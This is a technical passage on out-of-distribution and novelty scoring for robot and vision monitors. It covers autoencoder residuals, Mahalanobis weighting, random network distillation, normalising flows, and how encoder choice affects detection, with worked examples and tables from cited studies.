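Even an autoencoder that cannot copy every input may rebuild some anomalies perfectly. Suppose normal frames have two features that are always equal, with values between 0 and 1. The autoencoder can store just their average and output it twice. It then rebuilds the frame (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. It rebuilds (5, 5) exactly, with an error of 0, although no training frame resembled it. If the normal values are spread evenly, (5, 5) lies about 16 standard deviations from the mean, so a Mahalanobis score would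 flag it. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) warns that autoencoders can rebuild anomalies well even when the training data contain none, contrary to the usual assumption that anomalies are harder to rebuild. The table-clearing arm's autoencoder could likewise rebuild an unknown glass with the same edges and shading as the cups almost perfectly.

The autoencoder can also fail in the opposite way, by giving high errors to normal frames that contain harmless texture. A short code cannot store every thread of a patterned tablecloth, so the autoencoder blurs the pattern. The table below shows the errors for invented greyscale frames of 100 × 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Pixels not listed in the table have no error.

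| Frame | Pixel errors | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, cluttered | 6,000 textured pixels off by 0.2 | 0.024 |
| Normal, very cluttered | 7,000 textured pixels off by 0.2 | 0.028 |
| Plain board covering half the table | 5,000 board pixels off by 0.05; 3,000 textured pixels off by 0.2 | 0.013 |
| Small unknown glass | 5,000 textured pixels off by 0.2; 200 glass pixels off by 0.5 | 0.025 |

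The board is an anomaly that hides half the workspace, but its frame has the lowest error because the board's plain surface is easy to reconstruct and covers texture that is harder to reconstruct. The frame with the glass has a lower error than a very cluttered normal frame. No threshold separates the two anomalous frames from the two normal ones.

Scoring small patches separately makes the glass easier to detect. *Detecting Anomalous Faces with 'No Peeking' Autoencoders* (2018) mainly uses the largest residual (the difference between input and reconstruction) among an image's patches, which suits anomalies confined to a small area. In a 20 × 20 pixel patch half filled by the glass, the mean squared error is at least 0.125, compared with 0.04 in a fully textured patch. The board still goes undetected because its patches have an error of only 0.0025.

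### Weighting the residual

The autoencoder can also reconstruct the feature vector z instead of the pixels. A good encoder has already discarded much of the texture, and many features may change at once when the cups disappear behind the board. The residual is r = z − ẑ, where ẑ is the reconstruction, and the usual score is the sum of the squared entries of r, ‖r‖².

*ARES* (2022) spells out what this sum assumes. If every component of r followed an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the negative log-probability of r would be

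−log p(r) = (d/2) log 2π + ‖r‖²/2,

so ranking frames by ‖r‖² would be the same as ranking them by how improbable their residuals are. Real residuals rarely fit this description. *ARES* objects in particular to using one residual distribution for all inputs. In the table-clearing task, for example, a crowded table at the start is probably harder to rebuild than an empty one at the end. The paper proposes to adapt the score to where the input's code lies among the codes of normal data.

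Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, address the assumption of equal variances. Their method, Mahalanobis Residual Scoring, estimates the covariance C_r of the residuals on normal data and scores a new input by

S(r) = rᵀ C_r⁻¹ r = Σᵢ (uᵢᵀ r)² / λᵢ,

where the uᵢ are the principal directions of C_r and the λᵢ are the variances along them. An error counts for more in a direction where the autoencoder is normally accurate.

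For example, suppose the residual has two components with variances of 1 and 0.01 on normal frames. A normal frame with r = (1.5, 0.05) has a sum of squares of 2.25 and a weighted score of 2.5. An anomaly with r = (0.5, 0.6) has a lower sum of squares, 0.61, but a weighted score of 36.25, because its second component is six standard deviations from zero.

On one pair of datasets, fewer than a third of the directions accounted for over 90% of the variance in normal residuals. The ratio of OOD to normal squared error was 1.64 times as large in the remaining, lower-variance directions, where the weighting has the most effect.

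All the tests used medical images. The method ran on features from a frozen vision transformer and used a code of 128 numbers. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The average also includes images from unrelated medical applications, on which all four scores had an AUROC above 99.8%.

| Score | Tissue, other scanners | Tissue, other cancers or species | Chest X-rays, children instead of adults | Skin, other lesion types | Average of five |
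|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, sum of squares | 86.5 | 77.8 | 92.7 | 50.9 | 81.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.9 | 80.1 | 90.6 | 57.4 | 83.8 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis | 92.6 | 83.8 | 93.1 | 57.2 | 85.3 |
| MaRS | 93.4 | 83.4 | 94.0 | 59.2 | 86.0 |

The weighting clearly improved on the sum of squares, but its advantage over the normalised Mahalanobis score is much smaller, averaging 0.7 points. Di Salvo and colleagues report this advantage as statistically significant, but their paired test covers three training runs on each of five test sets, and the Mahalanobis results are the same in all three runs. MaRS has the practical advantage of needing no class labels, because subtracting the reconstruction removes much of the variation between kinds of normal image, so a single covariance can serve for all of them. A robot developer could therefore try it without dividing the demonstrations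 into stages.

One of the larger gains came on images from a different scanner, which is a covariate shift. On a robot, the same weighting could therefore increase false alarms after a change of lamp or camera. The developer should estimate C_r on demonstrations that the autoencoder did not train on, since residuals on training frames tend to be too small. The score misses any anomaly that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly, because a zero residual scores zero under any weighting.

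### Wild Visual Navigation

Depth sensors alone tend to mistake high grass for a solid obstacle. *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2023) uses feature-space reconstruction to learn which ground ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, can walk on. An operator drove the robot for a few minutes while a small network learned from the ground the robot crossed.

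The system divides each camera image into about 100 segments of similar colour. It averages the features of DINO-ViT, a vision transformer trained without labels, over each segment. It then scores how easy the ground is to cross by comparing the robot's commanded and actual velocity. The closer they match, the easier the ground is to cross. The system projects the robot's footprints back into earlier images to give each segment the robot walked over a traversability score between 0 and 1.

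Most of the image shows places the robot never stepped on. Some of these are trees, while others are grass just like the grass it has crossed. Labelling them all untraversable would make the robot too cautious. The system therefore trains an autoencoder only on the features of crossed segments, and converts the reconstruction error L of any other segment into a confidence that the segment resembles crossed ground:

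c = 1 if L < μ, and otherwise c = exp(−(L − μ)² / (2 (kσ)²)).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of L over the crossed segments, and k is a setting, normally 2. (The published formula omits the minus sign, without which c would exceed 1.) A segment whose error is two standard deviations above the mean gets c = 0.61, and one whose error is six above gets 0.01.

The second network learns to predict traversability, with a target of 0 and a weight of 1 − c for every segment the robot did not cross. Unvisited grass that looks familiar has almost no effect on training, while a tree with a high reconstruction error trains the network to predict that trees are untraversable. The novelty score is used here to weight training examples instead of stopping the robot, on the cautious assumption that unfamiliar ground is untraversable. The two networks share their hidden layers and train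 together while the robot walks.

In a woodland test, the operator drove the robot for two minutes over dirt and grass. The robot then reached 8 of 8 goals on its own, including some the operator had placed behind trees. In a park, it learned a gravel footpath in under two minutes. With learning switched off, it then followed the path in three runs of 0.55, 0.5 and 1.4 km, and the researchers corrected its heading at intersections where necessary. For the second run, they relaxed the settings by raising k to 3 and the share of unfamiliar segments allowed to pass as traversable from 15% to 30%. The robot then headed for muddy ground that resembled the path, and a person had to intervene.

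These tests measured goals reached, distance and interventions, but not how often the reconstruction error was wrong. An offline comparison on 209 hand-labelled images from three other sites comes closer to measuring this. Weighting by confidence raised pixel accuracy by about 5 percentage points over treating all uncrossed ground as untraversable, and adapting the decision threshold added about 7 more. On grassland, the confidence score alone classified 77.6% of pixels correctly and the full system 78.2%, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

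Accuracy also depends on where the robot learned. In the forest, a system trained on grassland classified 73.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 82.5% for one trained in the forest, even though the researchers had recorded the sites on the same day and within a few kilometres of each other. Frey and colleagues argue that this supports learning on site.

Some errors arose because dividing the image by colour sometimes put a wooden wall and a patch of grass in one segment, and averaging then mixed their features. *Wild Visual Navigation* (Mattamala, Frey and colleagues, 2024) added predictions for individual pixels and a segmentation method based on learned features. In a seven-minute session, a person steered the robot from a laboratory to a grass field. The new version correctly marked windows and closed glass doors as impassable, whereas the depth-based map marked them as passable.

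### Random network distillation

An autoencoder can fail because copying its input is a simple rule that may also work on anomalies. Random network distillation gives the network a target that follows no such simple rule. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced it for reinforcement learning, where the score rewards a program for visiting unfamiliar situations. A first network g, the target, has random weights that never change. A second network f, the predictor, learns to match the target's outputs on normal data. The novelty score is their disagreement:

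s(z) = ‖f(z) − g(z)‖.

The target's outputs are arbitrary, but they are useful because the predictor is trained to match them only on normal inputs and may not match them elsewhere. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the target is g(z) = sin z, normal data lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and the predictor has learned the straight line f(z) = z. The two differ by less than 0.005 on normal data but by 1.09 at z = 2. Real targets have many outputs, so the predictor is unlikely to match all of them by chance on an unfamiliar input.

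In theory, a predictor could match the target everywhere, and every input would then score zero. The 2018 paper raises this objection, noting that the target network itself would be such a predictor. The method therefore relies on gradient training not finding that solution. A predictor that is too small cannot match the target even on normal frames, so those frames score high. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* makes the predictor slightly larger than the target for this reason. Brief stages of a task may also score high because the predictor has seen few examples of them.

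The robot versions differ in what they feed to the two networks. *Failure Prediction at Runtime* puts the policy's frozen encoder in front of both. The predictor then learns from features instead of pixels, so a small set of successful rollouts is enough to train it. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* feeds in the planned actions along with the observation. Its score can rise when the policy plans an unusual action in a familiar scene, which no score on the image alone can detect, but a high score no longer shows whether the scene or the action was unusual.

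### Normalising flows and the likelihood paradox

A more direct approach is to learn the probability density of normal data and flag inputs with low density. A normalising flow does this with an invertible network h that maps each input x to a vector u of the same length. The developer trains the network so that normal inputs, once mapped, look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood of an input is then

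log p(x) = log p_Gauss(h(x)) + log |det ∂h/∂x|.

The last term, the volume term, accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around x. For example, if h multiplies a single feature by 10, the term adds log 10, because values of that feature are now ten times as far apart.

Likelihood can fail badly as a novelty score on images. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) recounts the best-known case, in which a flow trained on CIFAR-10 scored pictures of house numbers. The AUROC was below 10%, meaning that when a CIFAR-10 image was paired with a house number, the house number had the higher likelihood more than nine times out of ten. Reversing the score would have worked far better, but only for this pair of datasets. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) found the same reversal with PixelCNN, a model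 that predicts an image pixel by pixel, both for house numbers and for handwritten digits scored by a model trained on clothing pictures.

The OOD images in such cases are often simpler than the training images, as *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes. Suppose the 3,072 numbers in a normal CIFAR-sized image are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model has learned this distribution perfectly. The average log-likelihood of the normal images is −1.42 per number. Halving the contrast reduces the variance to 0.25 and raises the average to −1.04, which adds about 1,150 to the log-likelihood of a whole image. The model therefore scores the low-contrast images as more normal than the normal images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) summarises a more general analysis that also links the likelihood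 to the variance of the new data and the curvature of the learned density.

In this model the most likely image is uniform grey, with every number equal to 0, but it would almost never occur. The sum of the squares of 3,072 such numbers averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78, so almost all normal images lie in a thin shell, called the typical set, far from the point of highest density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether a likelihood is typical of normal data, so it can flag values that are too high as well as too low. The test detected the OOD data in several cases where plain likelihood had failed.

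Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from the same distinction and argue that the failure of a likelihood test does not prove that the density model is wrong. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, give a compatible explanation that attributes part of the failure to the model. Like a Mahalanobis score with one mean, the model relies on a single Gaussian even when the data form several groups. Replacing that Gaussian with a mixture lowered the likelihood of the OOD images in two pairs of datasets.

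Other remedies correct directly for how simple the image is. One subtracts the log-likelihood under a second, background model, much as the relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a background distance. Another adjusts for how well a standard compressor such as PNG can shrink the image. Uncorrected pixel likelihood is risky for a robot camera because a covered lens or a blank board close to the camera produces a smooth image, which can score as very normal.

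### Mapping an observation back to noise

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* applies a flow to the policy's observation vector o, which contains image features and the robot's state, such as its joint positions. The paper compares the ordinary log-likelihood with a new score, logpZO, which leaves out the volume term because that term is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

The flow comes from flow matching, a training method that connects data to noise along straight lines. For each normal observation o, the developer draws a random Gaussian vector ε and picks a point on the line between them, o_s = o + s(ε − o), with s between 0 and 1. A network v learns to predict the direction of the line from that point:

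v(o_s, s) ≈ ε − o.

To score a new observation, the monitor starts at o and follows the predicted directions from s = 0 to s = 1, ending at an estimated noise vector ε̂. The score is ‖ε̂‖². If the observation is normal, ε̂ should look like a draw from a standard Gaussian. In a simulated task of placing a square nut on a rod, o had 274 numbers, so normal scores should average about 274 with a standard deviation of about 23, and a score of 500 would be a clear anomaly.

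A score of 100 would be just as suspicious, at more than seven standard deviations below the average, but a monitor that flags only high scores would miss it. Leaving out the volume term therefore does not remove the typical-set problem. Using features instead of pixels probably makes the problem less severe, because a smooth image's feature vector does not necessarily map close to zero.

The paper's step-by-step description uses a shortcut that changes the meaning of the score. It takes one step, ε̂ = o + v(o, 0), instead of following the whole path. At s = 0 the network's only input is the observation, which carries no information about which ε the developer drew. The best prediction of ε is therefore its average, zero, so the ideal output is v(o, 0) = −o. A perfectly trained network would then give ε̂ = 0 for every normal observation instead of a Gaussian draw. The one-step score measures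 how far the network's output is from −o, which makes it closer to a reconstruction error than to a likelihood. Low scores are therefore not suspicious, but an unfamiliar observation can also score low if the network has learned to output −o there too.

In the nut task, computing logpZO took 0.04 seconds per step on a workstation graphics card, slightly longer than the interval between frames at 30 frames a second. The two most accurate of the nine scores that the paper compared in simulation were logpZO and random network distillation. *PREFAIL* (2026), a paper on robots that lift and place objects, argues that OOD-based detectors tend to declare a failure too early in the episode.

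*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* also reports that its learned scores sometimes responded more to simple parts of the robot's state, such as whether the gripper was open, than to the image features. Such a score could rise when the arm drops a cup but stay low when an unexpected hand enters the view. To monitor the camera, a developer can train the same score on the image features alone.

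## How the choice of image features changes the score

A novelty score depends on a frame only through its feature vector. If an encoder φ maps two frames x and x′ to the same vector, then S(φ(x), R) = S(φ(x′), R) for every score S, and no choice of distance, density or threshold can distinguish the frames. Any difference that the encoder keeps can raise the score, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

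Even a faint trace of an irrelevant difference can be enough for the Mahalanobis score. If an encoder shrinks the feature for the colour of the light a hundredfold, a new lamp adds a hundred times less to a Euclidean distance but just as much to the Mahalanobis score. In general, replacing every vector z by Az, where A is an invertible matrix, turns μ into Aμ and C into ACAᵀ, and the squared distance stays the same:

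(Az − Aμ)ᵀ (ACAᵀ)⁻¹ (Az − Aμ) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ).

Shrinkage limits this effect.

### What each encoder learns to keep

The ResNet encoders in robot monitors are usually trained on ImageNet to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. Training strengthens features that separate the classes. Photographs of the same class differ in lighting, position and size, so features that track those properties rarely help. The network also averages its features over all positions just before classifying, which removes much of the information about where things are.

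CLIP learns from hundreds of millions of captioned photographs by matching each image in a batch to its own caption rather than to the others. The image vector therefore has to encode what people write in captions, such as the kinds of object, the setting and the style. Captions may mention warm evening light, but they almost never give the position of a cup to the centimetre.

DINOv2 learns from photographs without labels or captions. Training produces several versions of each photograph with different crops, colours and blur. A "student" network has to give the same output for them as a "teacher" network, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. This rewards outputs that don't depend on tint or framing. A second task hides some patches from the student, which has to match the teacher's output for them, so patch features have to describe local content. DINOv3, the successor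 to DINOv2, uses more photographs and adds a loss term that keeps patch features from degrading during long training.

The policy's own encoder learns features that help predict the demonstrated actions. These include the position of the cup, because the gripper must go there. If every demonstration used the same lamp, training neither rewards nor penalises sensitivity to a different one, so the encoder's response is hard to predict. Randomly recolouring the training images teaches the encoder to ignore tint. A policy that starts from a pretrained encoder keeps some of that encoder's behaviour, and the hidden features of a VLA can also depend on the instruction.

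The table shows what these training methods suggest for three changes to the table-clearing scene. These are expectations, not measurements.

| Encoder | Warmer lamp | Unknown glass object | Cup moved by 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet | Weak to moderate | Clear if the glass is large in the image | Weak |
| CLIP | Weak to moderate | Clear if the glass is prominent | Very weak |
| DINOv2 | Weak | Clear, especially in patch features | Weak for the whole image, stronger in patches |
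| Policy's own | Unpredictable | Unpredictable; the glass may resemble a cup | Strong |

Moving the cup two centimetres is a small change for a general-purpose encoder. If the camera covers 1.2 metres of table and the developer scales the frame to 224 pixels across, the cup moves by fewer than four pixels. A common DINOv2 network uses 14-pixel patches, each covering 7.5 cm of table, so the cup moves by about a quarter of a patch. A common version of CLIP uses 32-pixel patches, each covering 17 cm.

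Whether a cup moved by 2 cm is novel depends on the demonstrations. If the operator placed cups all over the table, the shift is normal and the score should stay low. If the cup always stood on the same mark, the policy may close its gripper beside the handle. The shift could then cause a failure while barely changing a score computed on CLIP features.

### One vector per image or one per patch

An encoder that returns one vector for the whole image has to combine the features of all the image's patches. DINOv2 divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 = 256 patches. Suppose each patch has a single feature that varies between normal frames with standard deviation σ, independently of the other patches. The average over all 256 patches then has standard deviation σ/√256 = σ/16.

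If the unknown glass falls within one patch and shifts that patch's feature by 10σ, the average over all 256 patches shifts by 10σ/256, or about 0.04σ. That is 0.6 of the average's own standard deviation, well within normal variation. If each patch is scored separately, this one is 10σ from normal, and its position shows where the anomaly is.

| Change | Shift of the image average, in its own standard deviations | Largest shift of a patch, in its own standard deviations |
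|---|---|---|
| Glass in one patch, shifted by 10σ | 0.6 | 10 |
| Glass in four patches, each shifted by 10σ | 2.5 | 10 |
| New lamp, all 256 patches shifted by 0.5σ | 8 | 0.5 |

Averaging has the opposite effect on the lamp. The lamp shifts every patch slightly in the same direction, which is hard to detect in any one patch but easy to detect in the average, where the independent variations cancel. A monitor that uses one vector per image can therefore flag the harmless lamp and miss the glass. The contrast is weaker in real images, because their patches tend to vary together. If the patches varied identically, the average would have the full standard deviation σ, and the lamp would shift it by only 0.5 standard deviations. The glass would shift it by 0.04 standard deviations, making it even harder to detect than with independent patches.

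Vision transformers such as CLIP and DINOv2 usually supply a learned summary vector instead of a plain average. This vector can give the glass more weight than 1/256 if the glass resembles things that mattered in training, or less if it does not. Each layer also mixes information between patches, so the glass can change the features of neighbouring patches.

Scoring patches separately creates many more chances for a false alarm. With independent Gaussian features and a threshold of three standard deviations above the mean, a normal patch exceeds the threshold 0.135% of the time. The chance that at least one of a frame's 256 patches exceeds it is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)²⁵⁶, or 29%. Lowering this to 1% requires a threshold of about 3.95 standard deviations, which the glass in the example still easily exceeds.

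The developer must also choose which reference patches to compare with a new one. If they use only patches from the same position, the score is sensitive to a misplaced cup, but also to a bumped camera that shifts the whole view. Using patches from anywhere in the reference images makes the score tolerate the bump, but a misplaced cup then looks normal. Rolland and colleagues' patch-by-patch monitor compares each patch with reference patches from the same position and the same moment in the task.

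### Policy, CLIP and ResNet features on the same task

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, compared three encoders on a simulated task called Close Box. Two mobile robot arms had 24 seconds to fold in the three lids of a box. The researchers trained a diffusion policy on 50 demonstrations, then tested it on boxes of familiar sizes and on boxes scaled beyond the range in the demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 91% of episodes with familiar sizes and 41% of episodes with sizes outside that range.

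All three monitors used the Mahalanobis distance to reference data from 50 successful rollouts with familiar boxes. Each time the policy made a new prediction, the monitor computed this distance and added it to a running total for the episode. The threshold was the 95th percentile of the final totals in the same 50 rollouts. When the researchers computed each rollout's total, they left that rollout out of the reference data so that it was not scored against its own frames. They also tried nearest-neighbour scores with k = 1, 5 and 10, and found the Mahalanobis distance the most stable.

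The table gives the per-episode TPR and TNR as percentages, with failed episodes as the positives. The last column is the average time to the alarm in failed episodes with new box sizes.

| Features | Familiar sizes, TPR / TNR | New sizes, TPR / TNR | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own encoder | 25 / 98 | 100 / 0 | 1.6 s |
| CLIP | 100 / 95 | 100 / 0 | 8.2 s |
| ResNet18 | 100 / 95 | 100 / 0 | 15.5 s |

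With new box sizes, every monitor raised an alarm in every episode, including all those in which the policy closed the box. The alarms therefore gave no information about failure, only about novelty. Pooling both groups of episodes hides this, since the TNR is then 68% to 70% and the accuracy 78% or 79%. But a score that measured how much the policy's planned actions changed between predictions caught 99% of the failures with new sizes, with a TNR of 93%.

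The rates are identical, but the times show that the encoders responded with very different strength. The threshold was close to the total distance accumulated over a normal episode. If a normal episode lasts about 20 seconds, a monitor that reaches that total after 1.6 seconds must be accumulating distance about 12 times as fast as usual. The factor is about 2.4 for CLIP and 1.3 for ResNet18. Little in either image encoder's training required it to measure the size of a box precisely, but its features still held enough information about size to trigger an alarm in every episode.

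The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the policy's encoder received point clouds (sets of measured 3D points) while CLIP and ResNet18 received camera images. Agia and colleagues chose point clouds because a box 5% larger may not stand out in an image. The policy encoder's fast response may come from the geometry in its input as much as from its training on lid folding.

The results for familiar sizes need similar caution. The policy failed in only 9% of those episodes, so the TPRs are based on few failures. A running total also grows with time even when every frame is normal, so a failed episode that continues to the 24-second limit can pass the threshold because it lasts longer than a successful one. This may explain part of the 100% TPR of CLIP and ResNet18.

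In another simulated task, PushT, the policy had to push a T-shaped block into a target position, and the test blocks had unfamiliar sizes and proportions. Embedding distance worked well there, although its balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) stayed below 90%. The researchers conclude that unfamiliar observations happened to coincide with failure in this task. They do not report rates for each encoder on PushT, and they report no embedding scores for their real robot, which pushed a chair under a table, so the encoders were compared only in simulation. Agia's thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents the same experiments and figures, so it is not an independent test.

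### The same distance on 22 image networks

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) covers 22 vision transformers, with ImageNet as the normal data and five other photograph collections as OOD data. The table shows some of the study's miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 5% per image, averaged over the five collections. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and "base" and "large" are transformer sizes.

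| Network and training | Plain Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformer, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| Large CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet-12k then ImageNet | 29.7% | 29.2% |
| Base DINOv2 | 33.8% | 41.4% |
| Base transformer, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| Base CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 40.2% | 40.3% |
| Base transformer, ImageNet only | 45.7% | 45.0% |
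| Base transformer, ImageNet-21k only | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| Base EVA02, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k | 56.5% | 36.7% |

The first and last rows show the most extreme results for the plain score among all 22 networks, and they differ by 31 percentage points. Three rows show the same base transformer trained on different data, with miss rates from 35.7% to 53.2%. Accuracy at classifying normal images is a poor predictor of the miss rate. The base transformer trained on both collections classified 78.5% of normal images correctly and missed 35.7% of OOD images, while BEiT v2 classified 85.5% correctly and missed 40.2%.

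The relative score helped most where the plain score did worst, but it made results with DINOv2 worse. Results with DINOv2 also depended heavily on the kind of novelty. The plain score missed only 1.4% of OOD images from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, but 77.3% of those from SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet classes. An unfamiliar drinking glass among cups is closer to the SSB-Hard case.

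None of the 22 networks is a ResNet, the CLIP networks had all been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and no test used robot images. The ranking is therefore not a reliable guide to choosing an encoder for a robot. It does show that a developer who changes the encoder has to test the monitor again.

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of normal features that predict how well the distance works. One is local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates in how many directions the data spread out around a point. If r_j is the distance from z to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

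m(z) = −[ (1/k) Σⱼ log(r_j / r_k) ]⁻¹.

For points spread evenly in D dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^D, so r_j/r_k is about (j/k)^(1/D). The average of log(j/k) is close to −1 for large k, so m is approximately D. The study used k = 50 and averaged m over the data.

The other property is how quickly variance falls off within a class. The researchers sorted the variances λ_i along the principal directions from largest to smallest and fitted a straight line, log λ_i = a + s·i. A large |s| means that a few directions hold most of the variance. Neither property was sufficient alone, but networks with a low product m|s| tended to have lower miss rates. The researchers propose that reliable detection requires very compact classes when the data have few local directions, while more local directions give OOD images more ways to deviate.

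The researchers note that this correlation between networks need not hold within one network, so lowering the product won't necessarily improve a given encoder. They also rescaled each vector to z/‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 gives it length 1. They chose β using only normal images, at the most pronounced turning point of m|s|, which was a maximum for most networks. The gain was small. Over 21 networks, the average miss rate was 40.4% without rescaling, 37.6% with unit length and 37.2% with the chosen β.

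The base transformer trained only on ImageNet-21k got its best results mainly from low-variance directions, while some other encoders did well with a few high-variance directions. Dropping low-variance directions can therefore remove noise with one encoder and most of the useful signal with another.

Near-duplicate frames in robot video would distort m. A frame's 50 nearest neighbours may all come from one slow movement, which traces a curve in feature space, and m would then be close to 1 regardless of how varied the task is. To compute s, the developer has to replace the ImageNet classes with stages of the task.

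### Comparing a detector's features with a foundation model's

A monitor can check whether two encoders agree instead of relying on one. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) pairs YOLOv8, an object detector, with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. DINO is a foundation model, a general-purpose network trained on a large and varied collection of images. Its features may retain evidence of a half-hidden person that is missing from the detector's features.

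The two networks produce vectors with different meanings, so their distance says nothing without further training. The monitor first combines the detector's features at three image scales and relates them to the DINO vector. Two small networks then convert the detector's and DINO's features into vectors of 64 numbers each, e_d and e_w, and the safety score is their cosine similarity:

s(x) = e_d · e_w / (‖e_d‖ ‖e_w‖).

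Each training image is labeled by whether the detector missed at least one person. Training raises the similarity for images where the detector found everyone and lowers it for the others. At run time, low similarity triggers an alarm. Unlike the Mahalanobis monitors, this monitor needs examples of the detector failing.

Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the design also handles unfamiliar images safely, because unrelated vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The cosine of two random vectors of 64 numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.125, so it almost never reaches 0.843, the threshold below which the alarm is raised. But a trained network's output on an unfamiliar image is not a random vector, and two networks can produce similar wrong outputs, so an alarm is plausible but not guaranteed.

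The headline figures come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that also supplied the training images. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the test images. When the monitor's threshold was set to give false alarms on 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Recall is higher because the monitor rejects images in which YOLOv8 is likely to have missed someone; the monitor doesn't find any more people itself. The higher recall doesn't show how often a robot would have to stop.

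On COCO-O, which contains cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, the improvement was much smaller. Average recall rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for a nearest-neighbour score on the detector's features. On the bad-weather images, the category closest to a robot's conditions, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion claims 85% recall on both familiar and novel images, but its results support that figure only for COCO.

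The comparison with simpler monitors suggests that the combination of features matters. A network trained on the same failure labels but with only DINO features reached 69.1% recall on COCO. DINO features describe the image but not how the detector processed it, so they provide limited evidence of the detector's mistakes.

The choice of foundation model made little difference. Recall on COCO was 85.1% with DINO, 84.8% with SigLIP (trained on captioned images, like CLIP), 84.5% with CLIP and 84.4% with DINOv2. The researchers attribute DINO's lead to features that preserve fine visual detail rarely included in captions, such as partial occlusion and odd poses. A lead of 0.6 points over CLIP only weakly supports that explanation, especially since DINOv2, which also learned without captions, had the lowest recall. Elsewhere, the paper gives 84.5% for what appears to be the same DINO set-up,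 a discrepancy as large as DINO's lead over CLIP.

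## Changed appearance and changed content: how the scores respond

The operator of the table-clearing arm wants a monitor that ignores a new lamp but raises an alarm at the unknown glass. Whether one novelty score can do both depends on how far each change moves the feature vector. Suppose that a familiar frame lies at the average of the reference data, that the lamp moves its vector by a, and that the glass moves it by c. If the features have the same spread in every direction, the squared distance with both changes present is

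‖a + c‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖c‖² + 2 a·c.

The argument against relying on one score is that a distance measures the length of the total displacement but discards its direction. The lamp and the glass both displace the feature vector, so a single threshold can separate them only if the encoder makes harmless changes of appearance produce shorter displacements than unknown objects do.

If the lamp moves the vector by 3 units and the glass moves it by 5, a threshold of 4 separates them. It fails if a stronger lamp moves the vector by 6, or if a plate half hides the glass and the displacement shrinks to 2. The two changes can also partly cancel. If the lamp moves the vector by a = (3, 0) and the glass moves it by c = (−3, 2), the lamp alone scores 3, the glass alone about 3.6, and both together only 2. The monitor would then catch the glass under the old lamp at a threshold of 3.3, but miss it under the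 new one.

A distance to a fixed average ignores direction by definition, and so do nearest-neighbour distances. The Mahalanobis score measures length after rescaling the features. The energy score is not a distance and could in principle respond to content alone. Experiments have to determine whether changed appearance and changed content both move the feature vector, and which moves it more.

### Weather and unknown objects on the road

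In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested changed content and changed appearance separately. Their reference data came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes filmed from cars. For changed content, they used photographs of real objects left on the road and Cityscapes images into which a generative network had painted new objects. For changed appearance, they used artificial fog and lens flare, and real images of night and rain from another collection, ACDC. They added ACDC's clear-weather images to the reference data so that the night and rain images would introduce new conditions without also introducing a new camera.

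The table gives the percentage of images that a normalising flow flagged when its false-alarm rate on ordinary images was 5%. Grounding DINO detects objects from written descriptions, but the monitor used only its image encoder.

| Encoder | Real objects | Painted objects | Light fog | Dense fog | Lens flare | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 66 | 51 | 52 | 90 | 65 | 84 | 75 |
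| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 41 | 35 | 48 | 91 | 67 | 73 | 42 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 54 | 31 | 17 | 46 | 20 | 69 | 42 |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 84 | 98 | 64 | 100 | 95 | 98 | 65 |

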